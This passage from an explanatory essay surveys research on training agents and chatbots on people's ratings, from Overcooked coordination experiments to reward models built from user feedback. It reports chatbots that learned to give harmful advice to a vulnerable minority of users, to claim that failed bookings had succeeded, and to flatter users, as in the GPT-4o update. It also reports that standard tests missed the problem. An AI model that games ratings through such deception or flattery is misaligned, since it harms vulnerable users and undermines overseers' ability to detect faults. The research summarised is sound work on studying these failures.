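In a first experiment, 59 people compared this adjustable agent, with all weights set to 0 and no controls, to an agent trained only by playing with itself. Teams with the adjustable agent scored higher in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four. They may have preferred it only because their teams scored higher.

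The second experiment separated the effect of control from that of the score. In each of two kitchens, 116 people played three rounds with each of three versions of the agent. They chose the settings of the first version, could see but not change those of the second, and did not see those of the third. After each round, they rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows regression estimates of how much each factor changed these ratings when the others stayed the same.

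| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing fixed settings, compared with hidden ones | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Choosing the settings, compared with hidden ones | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more point of team score | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

People found the agent more predictable when they could see its settings, but they found it significantly more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose them. Choosing the settings raised both ratings slightly more than scoring one extra point, or one delivered dish, did. People also rated an agent higher when they thought it had followed its settings, especially if they had chosen them.

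People chose which version to play with in a final round. After adjusting for the score, McDonald and Gonzalez estimated that most people would choose the controllable partner in every kitchen. In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictable partners. But people had played only three rounds with the controls in each kitchen and may not have known which settings scored best.

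The pleasure of choosing is also hard to separate from the effect of getting settings that suit one's own style. The regression adjusts for the settings and the kitchen, but not for how well the settings suit each person. An experiment could separate the two by having some people choose their settings and then secretly giving them the same settings labeled "fixed".

The ratings and the choice of partner were only outcome measures. People's wishes influenced the agent through settings they controlled. This avoids the errors of an attitude model, at least when people know what they want and the designers have provided a setting for it.

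### Ratings in current Overcooked experiments

In recent Overcooked studies, researchers commonly ask people for their opinions of the agents but do not train agents on the answers. *CooT* (2025), for example, had people rank the agents by how well they cooperated, as a second measure alongside the score.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent without any human data. They first trained a population of artificial partners in many computer-generated kitchens, keeping copies from early, middle and late in training so that the partners differed in skill. The agent then learned to cooperate with these partners. It also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does, so this task encourages the agent to learn an action model.

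Seventy-three people played one game with this agent and one with each of five other agents, in random order. After each game, they rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" from 1 to 5. Teams with this agent had the highest average score, although it had never trained in the two kitchens used and four of the other agents had. People also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the others.

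People may have rated the agent higher simply because they scored most with it. The experiment also does not show that predicting the partner caused the higher ratings or scores. Removing the prediction task lowered the scores of teams of artificial agents, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that version with people.

A simple classifier trained on games with artificial partners could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state. In games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players said they had.

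The researchers could look for attitudes in the same way, by training a second classifier to predict frustration from the agent's internal state. They have up to 438 sets of ratings for this, six from each person. If the classifier predicted frustration better than the team's score alone does, the internal state would already contain some of the information that an attitude model needs, even though the agent was trained only to cooperate and predict the game.

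## Chatbots trained to earn good ratings from their users

Unlike the Overcooked researchers, chatbot developers train on people's ratings. They often first build a reward model, which predicts how well people will rate a reply, and then train the chatbot to write replies with higher predicted ratings. A reward model that predicts how users will rate replies to their own messages is an attitude model, and the predicted attitude is part of the chatbot's objective.

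### How the training works

Some reward models learn from people's choices of the better of two replies. The model scores each reply, and a logistic formula turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply. The formula is like the one that predicted votes for redistribution rules, but with a slope of 1, so a reply that scores one point higher is preferred with probability 0.73. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula fits people's choices as closely as possible.

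A company with many users can also learn from single reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user will add a heart to a reply from Meta's chatbot. The model makes this prediction from up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message and the reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples.

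Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. This is far higher than the correlations in the Hanabi study, but it is based on averages over huge numbers of replies, so it does not show how well the model predicts one person's reaction.

To train the chatbot, Han and colleagues had it write four replies to each prompt. The reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the best one. A penalty kept the chatbot from differing too much from its original version. As in the trust game, the planning happens during training.

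### Paid raters and users

Much of the data for reward models comes from paid raters, who usually judge conversations they took no part in. Like the annotators who scored customer-service conversations, they can say whether a reply looks good, but the reply has not helped or harmed them. Users, by contrast, rate replies about their own lives and plans.

This difference also affects what a chatbot can learn. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that a chatbot generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in their messages, so a chatbot trained on their ratings can learn which replies please which kind of person.

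### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues tested this risk with language models in the role of users. They set up four kinds of conversation:

- A user tells a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails where the user cannot see it.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time.
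- A user asks a political question that gives away their own opinion.

The chatbot started as a safety-trained version of Llama 3. After each batch of conversations, the researchers labeled the highest-rated ones thumbs-up and the lowest-rated ones thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with the new version. The ratings came directly from the simulated users, which served as the reward model.

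Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

The researchers designed these simulated users to reward such replies, so the experiment shows what training can do when users like this exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues call the setup for first-time harmful actions unrealistic.

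### Targeting a small minority

Most people would probably object to such advice, so in another version of the therapy experiment only some of the simulated users rewarded it. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to give it to them and behaved properly with everyone else. It did so even without being told that these users were gullible.

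A simplified example shows why this can be hard to notice. Suppose that 98% of users give a thumbs-up only to honest advice, and the other 2%, who are vulnerable, give one only to encouragement. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it likes gets one from everyone. The average rating rises by only two percentage points, although every vulnerable user now gets harmful advice.

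Standard tests did not reliably detect the problem either. Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots published tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Many of the harmful versions scored about the same as the original chatbot. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores did not differ from the original's.

### Remedies that failed or only partly worked

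The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the published tests, so a developer relying on those scores might have thought the remedy had worked.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but of the several sets of instructions they tried for the filter, none worked best everywhere. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk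 people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Asking the chatbot to reason before replying did not help. Its written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### What real users reward

Williams and colleagues did not test their chatbots on real people, partly for ethical reasons. Han and colleagues later gave users three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. Training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

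| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight on predicted approval got 28% more hearts, or about three more per 10,000 replies. It also scored considerably lower on the separate reward model for helpfulness. The three versions had the same reward models and training method, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of including predicted approval in the objective.

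The increase in "bye" shows that a reward model can be accurate on recorded conversations but a poor guide for planning. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this connection, and training on its predictions led the chatbot to say goodbye more often. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

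Real users sometimes approve of much riskier conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred less than once per thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

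This supports the assumption that some people reward replies that may harm them, but it does not show that training on ratings caused those replies. Neither study tested whether a chatbot in public use had learned to target vulnerable people.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

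OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer and more cautious account. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because users can favour agreeable replies.

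OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report training the same update without the ratings, so its account suggests that the ratings contributed but does not show how much. Han and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of how much ratings contribute, although it concerns a different chatbot.

The tests before release had looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response.

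A trial like this is a weak check on a model trained on ratings. OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in training. If users reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model. The expert testers were a more independent source of information, and OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid more attention to them.

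After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even if the ratings were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

### Liking an assistant that takes your side

Experiments can show whether people who like flattering replies are also better off with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people used a chatbot to discuss a real conflict from their past,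 and the chatbot either supported or criticised them.

The table shows how the supportive chatbot, compared with the critical one, changed people's answers in the third experiment. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

| What people reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| They were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
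| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A reward model trained on these ratings would favour the chatbot that made people less willing to apologise.

It is less clear whether this harmed them. The online community had not judged the real conflicts in the third experiment, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, but not what they did or how the relationships turned out. The comparison chatbot disapproved of people's actions, so people may have given it low ratings partly because they disliked being criticised. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because people tended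 to read neutral replies as support.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) divided 1,364 people into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that was either flattering, challenging or neutral, and the fourth had no chatbot. The neutral chatbot offered several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which they were doing or considering something unwise.

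People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one, and rated the conversations as more helpful. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people and did not become more open to being wrong.

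These harms are smaller than the ones Cheng and colleagues found. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral chatbot. Criticism from the earlier study's comparison chatbot may therefore explain part of the large differences in that study, although the two teams measured different things.

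Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. These people were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A single overall rating would combine these two judgements, so a developer might mistake the pleasure of feeling understood for evidence of good advice.

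### Ratings after the outcome

One reply to these findings is that developers ask for ratings too early. Someone who has just received advice has to guess how well it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a method that shows raters a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution and cannot see which models have it. The researchers score a purchase at 1 if it meets the need at the lowest available price, less if the customer overpays, and −1 if it does not meet the need. Buying nothing scores 0.

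Suppose that no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the assistant says so, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If it falsely claims that one does, the customer might be 90% sure of a good purchase and expect a score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. The lie therefore earns a better rating than the truth if the rating is based on this expectation, but a worse one if it is based on the actual score of −1, which the customer learns after discovering that the television lacks 8K resolution.

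Liang and colleagues trained one assistant on ratings given before the outcome of a purchase and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. In both cases, another language model made the purchases and gave the ratings. The researchers then tested the two assistants with 200 people, who rated their assistant after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

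| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the assistants were almost the same, even though one left them worse off on average than buying nothing would have. Collecting the training ratings at a different time made the assistant much more useful without making it noticeably less popular. This is strong evidence that better-timed ratings can help.

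It worked partly because the outcome was easy to check. The researchers had a list of every product's features, and participants had been told what they needed. A simulation of whether a friendship survives an argument would be much less reliable. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do not give the assistant an incentive to lie as long as its claims cannot affect the simulated outcome. But the assistant would still learn to give advice that works in the simulation, which may be bad in real life.

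### Why waiting is not enough

Asking people again later is easier than simulating outcomes, and OpenAI plans something similar by relying more on long-term satisfaction. But people may still prefer flattery after weeks of use. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people continued to find the flattering chatbot more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it, so a rating at the end of the third week would still have favoured it. The shoppers changed their minds because they learned that they had bought the wrong product, whereas someone who never apologises to a friend may not find out what an apology would have achieved.

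Developers could also reward a chatbot when people come back to it. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies were somewhat more likely to be active in the following week, but they warn that such long-term behaviour is hard to predict from individual replies. Return visits are also a doubtful measure of whether a chatbot helps people, because in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to the chatbot that told them they were right.

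### Limiting the weight of ratings

Developers can instead keep user ratings in the objective but give them little weight. Han and colleagues preferred the version of Meta's chatbot with a weight of 0.1, which received somewhat more hearts with little loss of helpfulness. Designers who reward robots for gaining people's trust must similarly choose how much weight to give that reward.

A small weight on predicted ratings protects users only if another part of the objective favours the better reply. Suppose a flattering reply has a predicted rating 0.4 higher than an honest one and a helpfulness score 0.1 lower, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.7. If the developer adds up the weighted scores, the flattering reply wins when the weight on ratings is above 0.07 ÷ 0.4, or 0.175, so a weight of 0.1 is safe. But if the helpfulness model lowers the score for flattery by only 0.01, the threshold falls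 to 0.0175 and a weight of 0.1 is no longer safe.

Han and colleagues suggest that future work use a stricter rule that rewards predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. This might stop a chatbot from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but it would not stop flattery that the helpfulness model also scores highly. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to distort a person's beliefs or choices.

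Ratings can also be useful outside the training objective. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer could use low ratings to choose which replies people review. The reviewers would also have to read some highly rated replies to find flattery.
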